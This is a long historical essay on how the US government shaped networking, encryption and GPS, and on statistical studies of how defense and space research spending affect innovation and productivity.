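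The Pentagon also made ARPANET sites adopt TCP/IP. According to the Internet Society (2016), the Department of Defense declared TCP/IP its standard in March 1982, and any computer that had not switched by January 1, 1983 would lose access to the ARPANET. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, had told each site to start writing the software by the beginning of 1982. Managers turned the old protocol off for a day in 1982 as a warning, and a few latecomers got extra time in the spring of 1983. That year the Pentagon moved its operational traffic to a separate network, MILNET, leaving the ARPANET to researchers.

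ARPA paid for a version of TCP/IP for Unix, the operating system that many universities used, and the University of California at Berkeley distributed it cheaply. Abbate reports that the Pentagon also set aside $20 million to help manufacturers write TCP/IP software for their own machines. A university that bought a new computer in the mid-1980s often got TCP/IP with it, even if the university had no dealings with the military.

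### Other networks of the 1970s

Packet switching did not depend on ARPA. Davies proposed a national network for Britain in the 1960s, but the Post Office, which ran the telephones, showed little interest, and the laboratory built a network only on its own site. The Post Office opened an experimental service in 1976. In France, Louis Pouzin's team at a government research institute built the CYCLADES network, which also made the computers at each end responsible for reliable delivery. Cerf and Kahn borrowed from its design. The French telephone authority preferred its own network, Transpac, and the government stopped paying for CYCLADES in the late 1970s.

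Transpac followed X.25, a standard that the world's telephone authorities adopted in 1976. Under X.25, the network set up each connection and delivered the packets in order. This reduced the work users' computers had to do, but the telephone operator kept control and could charge for each connection and for the amount of data sent.

Accounts differ on how strongly AT&T opposed the ARPANET. Hiltzik (2012), in *So, who really did invent the Internet?*, writes that it "fought tooth and nail against the ARPANet". The company did resist the idea. Its engineers told Baran that packet switching could not work, it made no bid in 1968, and in the early 1970s it turned down Roberts's offer to let it take over the network. But it also leased ARPA most of the lines, and one of its representatives coordinated the work of the regional telephone companies. Bolt Beranek and Newman, which dealt with AT&T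 throughout, recalled surprisingly little trouble. AT&T was willing to supply the ARPANET but not to invest in it, as one might expect of a monopoly with a profitable network of another kind.

Other companies were more interested. An association of airlines had an advanced message network for reservations by the mid-1960s. Tymshare, which sold computer time, built a network to reach its customers. BBN arranged financing for Telenet, a commercial packet network with Roberts as president. By 1981, Telenet served about 80 American cities. In the mid-1970s, IBM and Digital Equipment sold systems for linking the computers they made.

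These networks make it easier to picture what would have happened without government support than it is for aircraft or chips. Without ARPA, businesses would probably still have had packet networks by about 1980. But telephone companies would have run some of them and computer manufacturers would have designed others around their own products, and neither had much reason to let any network connect to any other on equal terms. Customers might eventually have forced them to. ARPA therefore appears to have influenced the direction of networking more than its rate of progress, which is unusual among the technologies the Pentagon supported.

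### The dispute of 2012

The question of who deserves credit for the internet came up again during the 2012 US presidential campaign. In July, President Obama told a rally in Virginia that "Government research created the Internet", and the Romney campaign (2012) presented the speech as an insult to entrepreneurs. Ten days after the speech, Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote in the paper that the claim was an urban legend. According to Physics Today's *Columnist* (2012), he thought the government's involvement had been modest and gave full credit to Xerox, whose Palo Alto laboratory had developed Ethernet, a way of connecting computers in the same building. He also quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that TCP/IP "languished" for 30 years in government hands until private companies built on it.

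Crovitz had cited Hiltzik's history of the Xerox laboratory, and Hiltzik replied the same day that the book supported the opposite conclusion. Cerf and Kahn had developed TCP/IP with government money, and Ethernet itself drew on an ARPA-funded radio network in Hawaii. Scientific American's *Yes, Government Researchers Really Did Invent the Internet* accused Crovitz of confusing Ethernet with the internet. Cerf gave Xerox credit for excellent work, but he said that it had linked only Ethernets to one another and that its method did not scale well, according to the Benton Institute's *Who Really, Really Invented the Internet?*

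Xerox has a better claim to the first internet than these replies suggest. In *FYI*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Peter (2012) quoted Taylor, who had left ARPA for Xerox, as saying that Xerox created the first internet in about 1975, when it connected its Ethernet to the ARPANET. So a company linked two different kinds of network at about the time Cerf and Kahn were working on the same problem. But the ARPANET belonged to the Pentagon, so we can't tell from this episode what Xerox would have done without it.

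Cowen's complaint about 30 lost years does not fit the dates. Cerf and Kahn published their design in 1974, 21 years before the government closed its main civilian network. The internet also grew quickly during those years. Mark Lottor, who kept the standard count, found 562 computers on it in August 1983 and about 4.9 million in January 1995, a doubling roughly every ten and a half months. Cowen's complaint is more justified about the internet's uses, since government rules kept ordinary business off the main network for most of that time.

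Some of the government's defenders also claim too much. Hiltzik writes that the internet could not have come into existence without ARPA and Taylor, and Ruttan writes that no other organization was prepared to pay for it. Both may be right that nobody else was offering the money in 1969, but that doesn't show what others would have done by 1980. Jack Haverty, who worked on the early internet, gives a more careful account in *XEROX/PUP and Commercialization* (2012). He writes that the government, besides funding research, kept "filling holes and removing obstacles" until its path was the easiest and most profitable one for companies to take. He is not sure whether anybody planned this.

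### The government backs the other standard

TCP/IP's main rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols that the International Organization for Standardization began developing in the late 1970s. Computer manufacturers, telephone authorities and governments took part. OSI split communication into seven layers, and committees negotiated a standard for each. European governments hoped it would keep IBM from dominating computer networks.

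In the mid-1980s the Department of Defense decided to move from TCP/IP to OSI, only a few years after it had forced everyone on the ARPANET to adopt TCP/IP. Cerf (2012), in *XEROX/PUP and Commercialization*, blames supporters of X.25 in the Pentagon's communications agency. He is less sure why the government's civilian standards institute also chose OSI, but he guesses that officials doubted other countries would accept a protocol from the American military during the Cold War.

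The Commerce Department turned this preference into a purchasing rule in 1988. From August 1990, federal agencies had to specify OSI protocols when they bought new network products. The European Community had adopted a similar rule in 1987. Governments have seldom tried so directly to choose a civilian technology through procurement. These governments had a detailed specification and a deadline, and several of the world's largest buyers agreed on both.

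Few agencies ended up using OSI. The products were late and expensive, and an agency could get a waiver. It could also satisfy the rule by buying a computer with OSI software, and then run TCP/IP on it. The TCP/IP specifications were free to read, and many computers already came with working TCP/IP software. Above all, an agency that relied on OSI alone would have cut itself off from everyone on the internet, where Lottor counted 313,000 computers in October 1990. The Commerce Department dropped the requirement in 1995.

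The Pentagon's 1983 order had worked because the Pentagon owned the network and could disconnect anyone who disobeyed. Only a few hundred computers had to be converted, and the software was new but already existed. The OSI rule governed what agencies bought, but nobody could make them use what they had bought. The government also undermined its own rule, because the National Science Foundation (NSF) had required TCP/IP on its network since 1985.

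Public money had also paid for the winning design, so this was not a victory of the market over the state. Users chose between the designs, and earlier subsidies had already given TCP/IP a lead that the later rule could not overcome.

### The NSF network and its closure

The NSF, which funds civilian research, built its network to connect five supercomputer centers and soon opened it to researchers in general. Its main lines, known as the backbone, carried 56,000 bits a second when they started in 1986. From 1988, a Michigan university consortium ran the backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. They raised its speed to 1.5 million bits a second and later to 45 million. The NSF paid about $58 million for this over eight years. The partners contributed more than that, and universities paid much of the cost of connecting to the network. The Pentagon shut down the ARPANET in 1990.

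NSF allowed the backbone to carry only traffic that supported research and education. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer 2024), says that NSF also told the regional networks it subsidized to look for commercial customers, who would help cover their costs. A regional network could therefore sign up a bank, but the bank could not send its ordinary business traffic across the country on NSF's lines, so somebody had to build other lines. Two new companies, PSINet and UUNET, were selling commercial service by 1990, and the next year they and a third network agreed to exchange traffic without charging one another.

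Vermeer writes that NSF intended its policies to lead to private long-distance networks. He relies on a history written by several participants, including the official who ran NSF's networking program, so the plan may look neater in hindsight than it did at the time. NSF also had to justify its budget to Congress, which would have been difficult if it had subsidized business traffic. Whatever NSF's motive, its limit on business traffic created a market for private networks.

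Shane Greenstein's *How the Internet Became Commercial* (2015) describes a messy transition. In 1990 the operators of NSF's backbone formed a company, ANS, which soon began to sell commercial access over the same equipment that carried NSF's traffic. Competitors complained that the public contract gave ANS an unfair advantage. NSF decided to replace its backbone with several competing private ones, which would exchange traffic at meeting points it helped set up. It closed its own backbone on April 30, 1995.

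Greenstein thinks this structure mattered a great deal because no company could decide which new services the others offered. Telephone regulation helped too. Since 1983 the Federal Communications Commission had exempted computer services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local ones, so a household could dial a nearby provider for the price of a local call. By the late 1990s more than nine in ten Americans could reach several providers this way.

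French officials steered their network more firmly than American officials did. In the early 1980s the French telephone authority began giving away small terminals called Minitels, which connected over Transpac to directories, banks, train bookings and shops. Millions of households had one years before the Web existed. But the authority controlled the terminals, the network and the billing, and the service changed little while the internet overtook it. France got ordinary people online sooner than the United States did, but its system was much harder for outsiders to improve. If AT&T had accepted the ARPANET in the early 1970s, the American network might have resembled the French one.

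### The Web

Most people started using the internet because of the World Wide Web, which came from CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and not from the Pentagon. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it there in 1989 as a way to keep track of information while researchers came and went. The Web runs on top of TCP/IP, so he needed no permission from anyone who operated the network. In April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software. The University of Minnesota had recently announced fees for some users of Gopher, a competing system that was then more popular, and many of them moved to the Web.

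The Web became easy to use with Mosaic, a browser that displayed pictures and text on the same page and soon ran on ordinary personal computers. Marc Andreessen, Eric Bina and others wrote it at an NSF-funded supercomputing center at the University of Illinois and released it in 1993. Andreessen then co-founded Netscape, which released a browser in 1994.

Hiltzik counts the Web as a government achievement because governments pay for CERN. They also paid for the Illinois center. But CERN's member states were funding particle physics and NSF was funding supercomputing, and neither had asked for a publishing system for the general public. CERN and the Illinois center probably sped up the Web's arrival by giving talented people computers, time and a good deal of freedom, but Berners-Lee and Andreessen chose its direction.

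### The attempt to hold back encryption

Commerce on the Web created large civilian demand for strong encryption, because customers would not want to send credit card numbers over a network where strangers could read them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the FBI wanted to keep their ability to eavesdrop.

Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government used encryption. Then academics with NSF funding invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. According to Vermeer, the NSA tried to get NSF to stop paying for such research, and when that failed it turned to the rules on arms exports. After bad publicity and congressional hearings, the NSA negotiated with universities and in 1979 helped reach an agreement on limited review of research papers. The agreement lasted for some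 time, but it did not cover the software industry that grew up afterwards.

The government classed strong encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s companies could readily export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer can try them all. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used this method to break a message from the export version of Netscape's browser, using about 120 computers for eight days. The American version had 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key would have taken the same computers 2⁸⁸ times as long, or almost 7 trillion trillion years.

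In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the Clipper chip as a compromise. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys. Each chip also had a permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted a block containing its serial number and the key for that call, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a warrant could record the block, get the two halves from the agencies, decrypt the key for the call and listen.

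Clipper was voluntary, and the administration hoped to establish it through government purchases. AT&T had planned to sell a device that encrypted calls with an ordinary standard. Officials persuaded it to use Clipper instead, and the Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of the devices. Few private customers wanted a telephone to which the government held the keys, whereas airlines had wanted the air-cooled engines that the Navy favored.

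Companies objected that foreign customers were unlikely to buy equipment that American police could unlock, and that foreign competitors could sell them something better. They also objected that outside experts could not check the secret method for weaknesses. Civil liberties groups feared abuse of the stored keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze of Bell Labs found that the receiving chip tested the block of data with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could find a false block that passed in about 65,000 attempts, which took less than an hour, and then make a scrambled call that police could not unlock. Clipper was effectively defunct by 1996.

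The export limits lasted longer. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm. At the end of that year the administration allowed exports with 56-bit keys if companies promised to develop a way for the government to recover the keys. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Meanwhile, courts were considering whether a ban on publishing encryption code violated free speech, and a majority of the House had cosponsored a bill to loosen the controls. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single review.

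Vermeer is warier of using this case as a model for AI than the others, and thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption worldwide. But the people the intelligence agencies worried about most were motivated enough to get it anyway. There is also some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign ones. The ban on supersonic flight over land was much easier to enforce, because airliners can't be hidden, and they can't be copied and sent abroad over a telephone line as software can.

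The controls did change what companies built. Developers added weak "export-grade" encryption options to their products, and many left them in after 2000 so that old and new software could work together. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and websites into using this weak encryption, which by then anyone could break with about $100 of rented computing time.

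## GPS: a military system with mostly civilian users

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the strongest example of state direction among these technologies, because the US military designed it, paid for it and still runs it. RAND's *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* put the cost at about $10 billion over two decades. But the government kept control only of the satellites and their ground stations. Anyone could build a receiver, and most uses of GPS now depend on receivers that private firms designed.

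### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts the time and its position. The signal travels at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second, so it takes about 0.07 seconds to arrive from a satellite 20,000 kilometers overhead. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With one distance, the receiver could be anywhere on a sphere centered on that satellite. The sphere around a second satellite cuts the first in a circle, and a third sphere cuts that circle at two points, one of which is usually far out in space.

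Three satellites would therefore be enough for a receiver with a perfect clock. But an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 meters, and the cheap quartz clock in a receiver can't keep time that well. The designers' answer was a fourth satellite. The receiver's clock is wrong by the same amount in all four measurements, so the receiver can treat that amount as one more unknown. For a satellite at position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the measured distance ρᵢ is

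ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

where (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is how far its clock is ahead. Four satellites give four equations for the four unknowns x, y, z and b. Bradford Parkinson, in *NAVSTAR*, an early briefing on the program he directed, explained that listening to a fourth satellite was cheaper than giving every user an accurate clock.

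Solving for b also gives the receiver very accurate time, which phone networks and power grids use to keep their equipment synchronized. Weeden (2025), a policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, thinks this timing is probably worth more to the economy than positioning is.

### Three military programs

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, two physicists at Johns Hopkins University worked out its orbit from the drop in pitch of its radio signal as it passed. A colleague, Frank McClure, saw that a navigator could reverse the method and use a known orbit to find an unknown position. The Navy needed this for its missile submarines and had a system called Transit fully working by 1964. *The Origins of GPS, and the Pioneers Who Launched the System*, by Parkinson, Powers and colleagues, describes its limits. Transit was no use to aircraft, and a submarine could get a fix only every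 few hours, had to expose its antenna for 10 to 16 minutes, and got no altitude reading. A one-knot error in the crew's estimate of their speed would put the position off by about 370 meters.

The Air Force wanted continuous positions in three dimensions. A secret 1966 study for its program, later called 621B, compared the possible designs and described one with four satellites and a cheap receiver clock. Meanwhile, a second Navy program, Timation, was putting very stable clocks into orbit. In April 1973 William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, told the services to combine their work in one office under the Air Force. A Pentagon board rejected Parkinson's first proposal that August because it was mostly 621B. He and a small staff worked out a joint design over Labor Day weekend, and the Pentagon approved it in December.

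People who took part still argue about who deserves credit for GPS. According to Stanford News, the signal came from 621B, the clocks from Timation and the orbits from Transit, but others trace the orbits to Timation. Richard Easton, whose father led Timation, thinks Parkinson makes too much of the weekend meeting (*Was GPS invented at "Lonely Halls"?*). All the candidates worked for the armed services, so who gets the credit makes little difference to how much the government steered GPS.

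The Pentagon mainly wanted to deliver weapons precisely and to stop the services from buying a different navigation device for every job. It also wanted a signal that was hard to jam and receivers that did not transmit, since a transmission could give away a soldier's position. This last requirement mattered a great deal to civilians, because any number of them could listen to the broadcast without taking anything away from military users.

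The satellites broadcast a precise code for the military and a simpler one that civilians could use. Many military receivers also used the simpler code to lock on to a satellite before switching to the precise one.

The Air Force tried several times to cancel GPS, as late as 1982, when it objected that there were "too many black boxes on the airplane", according to Nextgov's *Found in Space* (1998). Parkinson thought the Air Force's indifference had helped, because it left his office free to build the system. So a small program office and its supporters at the top of the Pentagon set the goal, not the service that was supposed to be the system's main customer.

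### Civilian access and flight 007

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it was operational. According to many histories, this announcement gave civilians access to the system.

The earlier record contradicts them. In a 1973 memo, Clements had already told the designers to consider civilian needs. Parkinson mentioned in his briefing that the program would offer receivers to civilians, and the Pentagon announced a policy of civilian access in 1981. Weeden found no order that changed the program after the shootdown. He thinks the statement mattered because it gave civilian agencies a presidential promise to cite in later arguments with the Pentagon.

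The government therefore opened GPS to civilians on purpose, but it did not foresee many of the uses. When Parkinson's office briefed the head of the Coast Guard, the Coast Guard suggested that harbor pilots could carry a portable receiver aboard a ship to guide it in through fog. The program's planners had not considered this use.

### Surveyors and soldiers

Surveyors went much further beyond the plan. The program aimed for a horizontal error of no more than 16 feet half the time, but surveyors wanted to get within centimeters and were willing to wait. They measured the radio wave that carries the code, which has a wavelength of only 19 centimeters, instead of timing the code itself. A good receiver can measure which part of the wave is arriving to within a few millimeters, but not how many whole waves lie between it and the satellite. Surveyors therefore put one receiver at a known point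 and another at the point they wanted to measure, and recorded the same satellites from both, often for an hour or more. As the satellites moved, only one set of whole-wave counts would keep fitting the measurements.

In the early 1980s a team at MIT built a survey receiver that did this without the codes. While the Air Force was still launching its test satellites, surveyors could already measure the distance between two points hundreds of times more precisely than the program had promised to locate a soldier.

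A few years later the military had to turn to the same industry, because the Army did not have enough receivers for the 1991 Gulf War, fought in a desert with few landmarks. The Army got special approval to buy civilian ones. Estimates of the number are over 8,000 (Air Force Reserve Command), more than 9,000 (Nextgov) and more than 10,000 (the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System*, 1995). Many were small sets made by Trimble Navigation, a California company, and used only the civilian code. The Pentagon had been deliberately degrading that code. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*, the Pentagon stopped doing so during the war so that its troops could use the commercial receivers.

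### Selective Availability

The Pentagon had started to worry that the civilian code was too accurate. Engineers had expected errors of about 100 meters, but tests in the 1970s gave 20 to 30, and an enemy could use the same signal to aim a missile. In response, the Pentagon began using Selective Availability (SA) in 1990. SA made the satellites' clocks slightly and unpredictably wrong, and could also add errors to the orbit data they broadcast. A clock error of 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) changes a receiver's measured distance to the satellite by 30 meters. Military receivers had a key that let them remove the errors.

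The National Geodetic Survey, in *Data From the First Week*, compared positions from a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky, just before and after the government switched SA off. The radius containing 95 percent of the positions shrank from 45 meters on May 1, 2000, to 6.3 meters on May 3. The station had a high-quality receiver that could correct for delays in the upper atmosphere. Ordinary users could expect accuracy of 10 to 20 meters or better, according to the US government's *Selective Availability* page.

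By then, many civilians had been getting around SA for years with a method called differential correction. An operator sets up a receiver at a precisely surveyed point, and the receiver compares its measured distance to each satellite with the true distance. If the measurement for one satellite is 40 meters too long, a boat 50 kilometers away will get nearly the same error, because most of the error comes from the satellite itself. The station sends out the correction by radio, and the boat's receiver subtracts 40 meters. The method also removes most of the error from the atmosphere, so a fisherman with corrections could get a better position than a soldier with the military signal alone.

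The Coast Guard, then part of the Department of Transportation, broadcast these corrections to ships free of charge and gave them an accuracy of 1 to 3 meters. One part of the government was thus paying to remove errors that another part was paying to add. The FAA planned to do the same for aircraft by satellite, which would cover far more territory than a coastal radio station could. Weeden writes that the Pentagon saw the FAA's system as a threat to national security. (SA ended before that system was ready for aircraft to rely on.)

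In March 1996 President Clinton promised to end SA within ten years, which gave the Pentagon time to develop another way of denying GPS to an enemy. The Pentagon did so in four years. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said that the military had shown it could block the signals in one region, and that officials expected ending SA to have minimal impact on national security. He also wanted to help civilian users and encourage new applications. Europe had started its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 1999, and keeping GPS deliberately inaccurate would have strengthened the case for it.

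Differential correction had probably also left SA with little military value wherever an enemy could receive the corrections. As with the limits on exported encryption, the people who most wanted the better product had found a way to get it. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without SA.

### What GPS has been worth

*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019) estimated what GPS was worth to the American private sector from 1984 to 2017. The researchers worked for RTI International, a research institute, and the government's standards agency paid for the study. They interviewed nearly 200 experts, surveyed land surveyors and smartphone users, and examined ten industries.

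For each industry, the study considered what would have happened if civilians had never had GPS. It assumed that most industries would have used Loran, an older network of ground-based radio transmitters, and that Loran would have received more investment and covered the whole country. The study counted no benefit from GPS where Loran would have been good enough, so it put the benefit to shipping at close to zero, even though ships rely on GPS everywhere.

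Their total was $1.35 trillion in 2017 dollars, within a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. Telecommunications accounted for $686 billion of it, vehicle fleet management for $325 billion, and location services on phones and similar devices for $216 billion.

The telecommunications figure is the least certain. O'Connor and colleagues estimated it at $686 billion based on what consumers would pay for faster connections, but got only $81 billion when they used what phone companies would pay for radio spectrum. The lower figure would reduce their total to about $750 billion, which is below the low end of their range.

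The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, found the conclusions seemingly contradictory because O'Connor and colleagues called GPS transformative but assumed that Loran would have kept improving without it. Both can be true. But Loran was also a government system, so the estimate compares one public system with another and shows little about what private firms would have done.

About 90 percent of the benefits came after 2010, although GPS had been fully operational since 1995. Most of the value depended on smartphones and fast wireless networks, which Parkinson's office did not help design.

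### Would a private firm have built it?

One American company, Geostar, tried to locate aircraft, and later trucks and trains, by satellite between 1983 and 1991. Unlike GPS, its design called for the customer's equipment to exchange signals with the company's satellites, and for a central computer to work out the position and send it back. Such a system suits a business because the company can detect and bill every user, but it doesn't suit an army, whose soldiers would have to transmit and would all depend on one site. Geostar suffered equipment failures and launch delays and could not raise the $100 million to $200 million it still needed. By then, GPS receivers were also arriving at competitive prices.

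No private company has built a rival on the scale of GPS. Russia, China and the European Union each have a global system, and Japan and India have regional ones, all of them public. Europe came closest to a private system. It wanted companies to pay two-thirds of the cost of deploying Galileo in return for the right to run it, but the talks collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers paid instead. This is good evidence that companies will not take on such a project when their customers can already use GPS for free, but weaker evidence about what companies would do if GPS did not exist and they could charge more.

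By the late 1990s, private investors could pay for enough satellites. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a network of 66 satellites for mobile phones, although it went bankrupt in 1999, less than a year after starting service. Its satellites now also provide a timing and positioning service. Xona, a California start-up, launched the first production satellite of a planned commercial navigation network in 2025.

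Phone companies would also have found ways to locate their customers without satellites. The first iPhone, released in 2007, had no GPS receiver, and Apple soon added a feature that estimated its position from phone towers and Wi-Fi hot spots. But the company that mapped the hot spots had used GPS to do it.

A private satellite system would probably have arrived decades after GPS began, and it might well have been a subscription service like Geostar's. So the government probably changed the direction of satellite navigation as well as speeding it up. The military needed receivers that didn't transmit, and officials repeatedly considered charging civilians but never did. As a result, companies could use the signal in any product, free and without permission.

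### What the United States still controls

In 2026 the US government still owns the GPS satellites, operates them through the Space Force, and decides what signals they broadcast. It can jam the civilian signals in a war zone while its own forces use M-code, a separate encrypted signal. But it has much less control over satellite navigation as a whole.

In the 1990s some officials hoped that if GPS was good enough and free, no other country would build a rival, and everyone would depend on a system that the US military controlled. The United States tried several times to talk Europe out of Galileo, but Weeden thinks these attempts only strengthened European support for it. The Europeans then planned to put Galileo's protected signal on top of the US military's M-code, so that the United States could not jam one without jamming the other. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary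 of defense, wrote to European defense ministers for help, but they had no say over Galileo's design. In a 2004 settlement, Europe moved its protected signal, and both sides agreed to make their civilian signals work together.

Many smartphones now use American, European, Russian and Chinese satellites at the same time. If Washington switched off civilian GPS, they would still work, but equipment that relies on GPS alone would not, and much of that equipment is American. O'Connor and colleagues estimated that an outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, though they assumed the foreign systems would fail too.

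Because of the 2004 agreement, civilian signals from different systems are now so close in frequency that one jammer can block them all. Attackers can also broadcast false signals, which affected more than 1,500 flights a day in 2024, mostly in or near war zones. Weeden adds that US export controls have restricted sales of receivers with well-known defenses against such attacks, and that new civilian GPS signals are years late. In July 2024 the government's advisory board warned that Galileo and China's BeiDou were offering more advanced services and better protection against jamming and false signals than GPS.

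## What statistical studies find about defense spending and innovation

People write histories of GPS and the integrated circuit because those technologies succeeded, so the histories are a biased sample. Suppose five in every hundred new technologies become important, whether or not a government funds them. A historian who studied only the important ones with military funding might conclude that the funding made them succeed. Studying failures such as the Navy's Tinkertoy and the supersonic airliner helps guard against this mistake, but nobody knows how many other failures historians have forgotten.

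Statistical studies cover all the contracts or applicants in a program, including those that led to nothing, and compare places, industries or firms that got money with similar ones that got less or none. (The study of AT&T's consent decree did this with patents.) The main difficulty is that officials don't hand out money at random. If they choose industries that are about to grow anyway, the growth will look like a result of the funding. Economists therefore look for funding that changed for reasons unrelated to the recipients' prospects.

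### Private research and national productivity

Governments change defense budgets mostly for political and military reasons, and rarely because an industry's research looks promising. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used this to study whether public research money adds to private research or replaces it. Their data covered industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France. They used predicted changes in defense research spending to isolate the part of public funding that did not depend on how well an industry was doing.

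Moretti and colleagues found that when government funding for research in an industry or firm rose by 10 percent, its privately funded research rose by 5 to 6 percent. They also found that private research rose in the same industry in other countries, and that the additional research made firms more productive.

These findings are about how much research is done. If most defense money goes to aircraft makers, aircraft will also make up a larger share of a country's research, but the study can't show whether those makers worked on different kinds of aircraft.

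Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, warns that results from any one program may not represent public research as a whole. Fieldhouse and Mertens avoid this problem in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025) by studying the entire United States. They used budget documents, speeches and newspapers to work out why Congress made each large change in research funding at five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They excluded 46 of the 257 changes because these were responses to short-term economic conditions, such as a recession. They then tracked business productivity, the amount that firms produce from a given quantity of labor and capital, for up to 15 years after the remaining changes.

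Fieldhouse and Mertens found that an increase in nondefense research large enough to add 1 percent to the government's accumulated stock of research raised productivity by about 0.2 percent after 15 years. They estimate the return at 140 to 210 percent, meaning that an extra dollar in the stock of nondefense research adds $1.40 to $2.10 to annual output. For defense research, they found no lasting rise in productivity, but their estimates were so imprecise that they call the results inconclusive.

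Their results also complicate the finding that defense research encourages private research. About five years after an increase in defense research, the stock of private research was up to 85 cents higher for each added defense dollar, but in the longer run it fell by up to 88 cents. Moretti and colleagues may have measured mostly the earlier rise in private research.

Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that defense research might do less for productivity because much of it is secret and because a larger share of its funding than of nondefense research funding goes to developing particular products. Up to 66 cents of each dollar added to defense research went to development, while up to 32 cents of each dollar added to nondefense research went to basic research, which other people can use in more ways. Consistent with this explanation, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) found in *The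 Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that American public research also raises growth in other countries, mainly outside the OECD, and that most of the effect comes from nondefense research.

Still, 15 years is a short time for measuring the benefits of defense research. Most of the measured benefits of GPS, for example, came more than 35 years after the Pentagon approved its design. Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge that the benefits of defense research may take longer to appear. They also studied research funding, whereas much of the military's influence on early chips came from buying them.

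### The space race

NASA was a civilian agency, but Congress created it in response to Sputnik. People who want governments to set ambitious technical goals often cite its moon program. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) estimated the program's effect on American manufacturing.

NASA may have favored contractors in places that were already about to boom. To address this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA documents about Soviet space technology. They searched American patents from before Sputnik for similar work to identify the counties and industries that were well placed to join a space race nobody yet expected. They then compared manufacturing in those places with manufacturing elsewhere from 1947 to 1992.

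Employment, output and capital in the industries favored by the moon program grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to others, according to *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about a paper on the program. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighboring counties. Each dollar of spending added only about 30 cents to output. Firms hired more people and produced more, but they did not become more productive, even by the early 1990s. In the view of Kantor, one of the researchers interviewed, the program combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas", which would mean that it affected the rate of innovation but not its direction.

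A comparison between counties can't detect a benefit that reached all of them, however. NASA was one of the first buyers of integrated circuits, and cheaper chips helped factories across the country, including those in counties with no space contractors. National data can capture such benefits. When Fieldhouse and Mertens repeated their analysis with changes in NASA's funding alone, productivity eventually rose by about as much as it did for nondefense research in general. But much else changed in the American economy in the decades after Apollo, and national data can't fully separate those changes from the effects of NASA's funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda*, published in June 2026, says that estimates of the returns to public research vary greatly with the method and the data, and the two studies of NASA are a good example.

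### Wartime research and the move into electronics

The best evidence that military research money changed the direction of invention comes from the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), signed more than 2,200 research contracts with universities and companies, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the wartime peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of all the contracts and linked them to patents filed from 1930 to 1970.

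"America, Jump-Started" (Gross and Sampat, 2023) divides American invention into clusters, each a single field of technology in a single county, and calculates the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) funded. Before 1940, patenting had grown at the same rate in clusters that later got a lot of OSRD money as in those that got little. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

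The largest was in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the agency set up its radar laboratory at MIT. OSRD funded 45.5 percent of the county's communications patents in the 1940s. Patenting in that field grew almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to its old level afterwards, and by 1965 was more than ten times its prewar level.

Gross and Sampat checked whether the later growth simply came from OSRD's own contractors, or from government research money that kept flowing to the same places. Neither explained it. New companies started up in the funded clusters and others moved in, so the wartime work seems to have brought together enough people and firms for the growth to continue without the agency. Kantor and Whalley found nothing similar around NASA's contractors. OSRD may have done more because it put researchers into fields that hardly existed, although the two studies also measure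 different things, patents in one case and manufacturing in the other. (Gross and Sampat cite a 2022 draft of the space study for a large effect on output, which the published version does not find.)

OSRD funded very different fields from the ones American inventors had been working in. Radar accounted for 6.6 percent of OSRD patents, but only 0.2 percent of all American patents from 1933 to 1940. To see whether invention across the country shifted, Gross and Sampat compared patents granted in the United States with those in Britain and France. In the fields OSRD had funded most heavily, patenting increased over 50 percent more in the United States after the war than in the other two countries. The shift was mostly toward electronics and communications.

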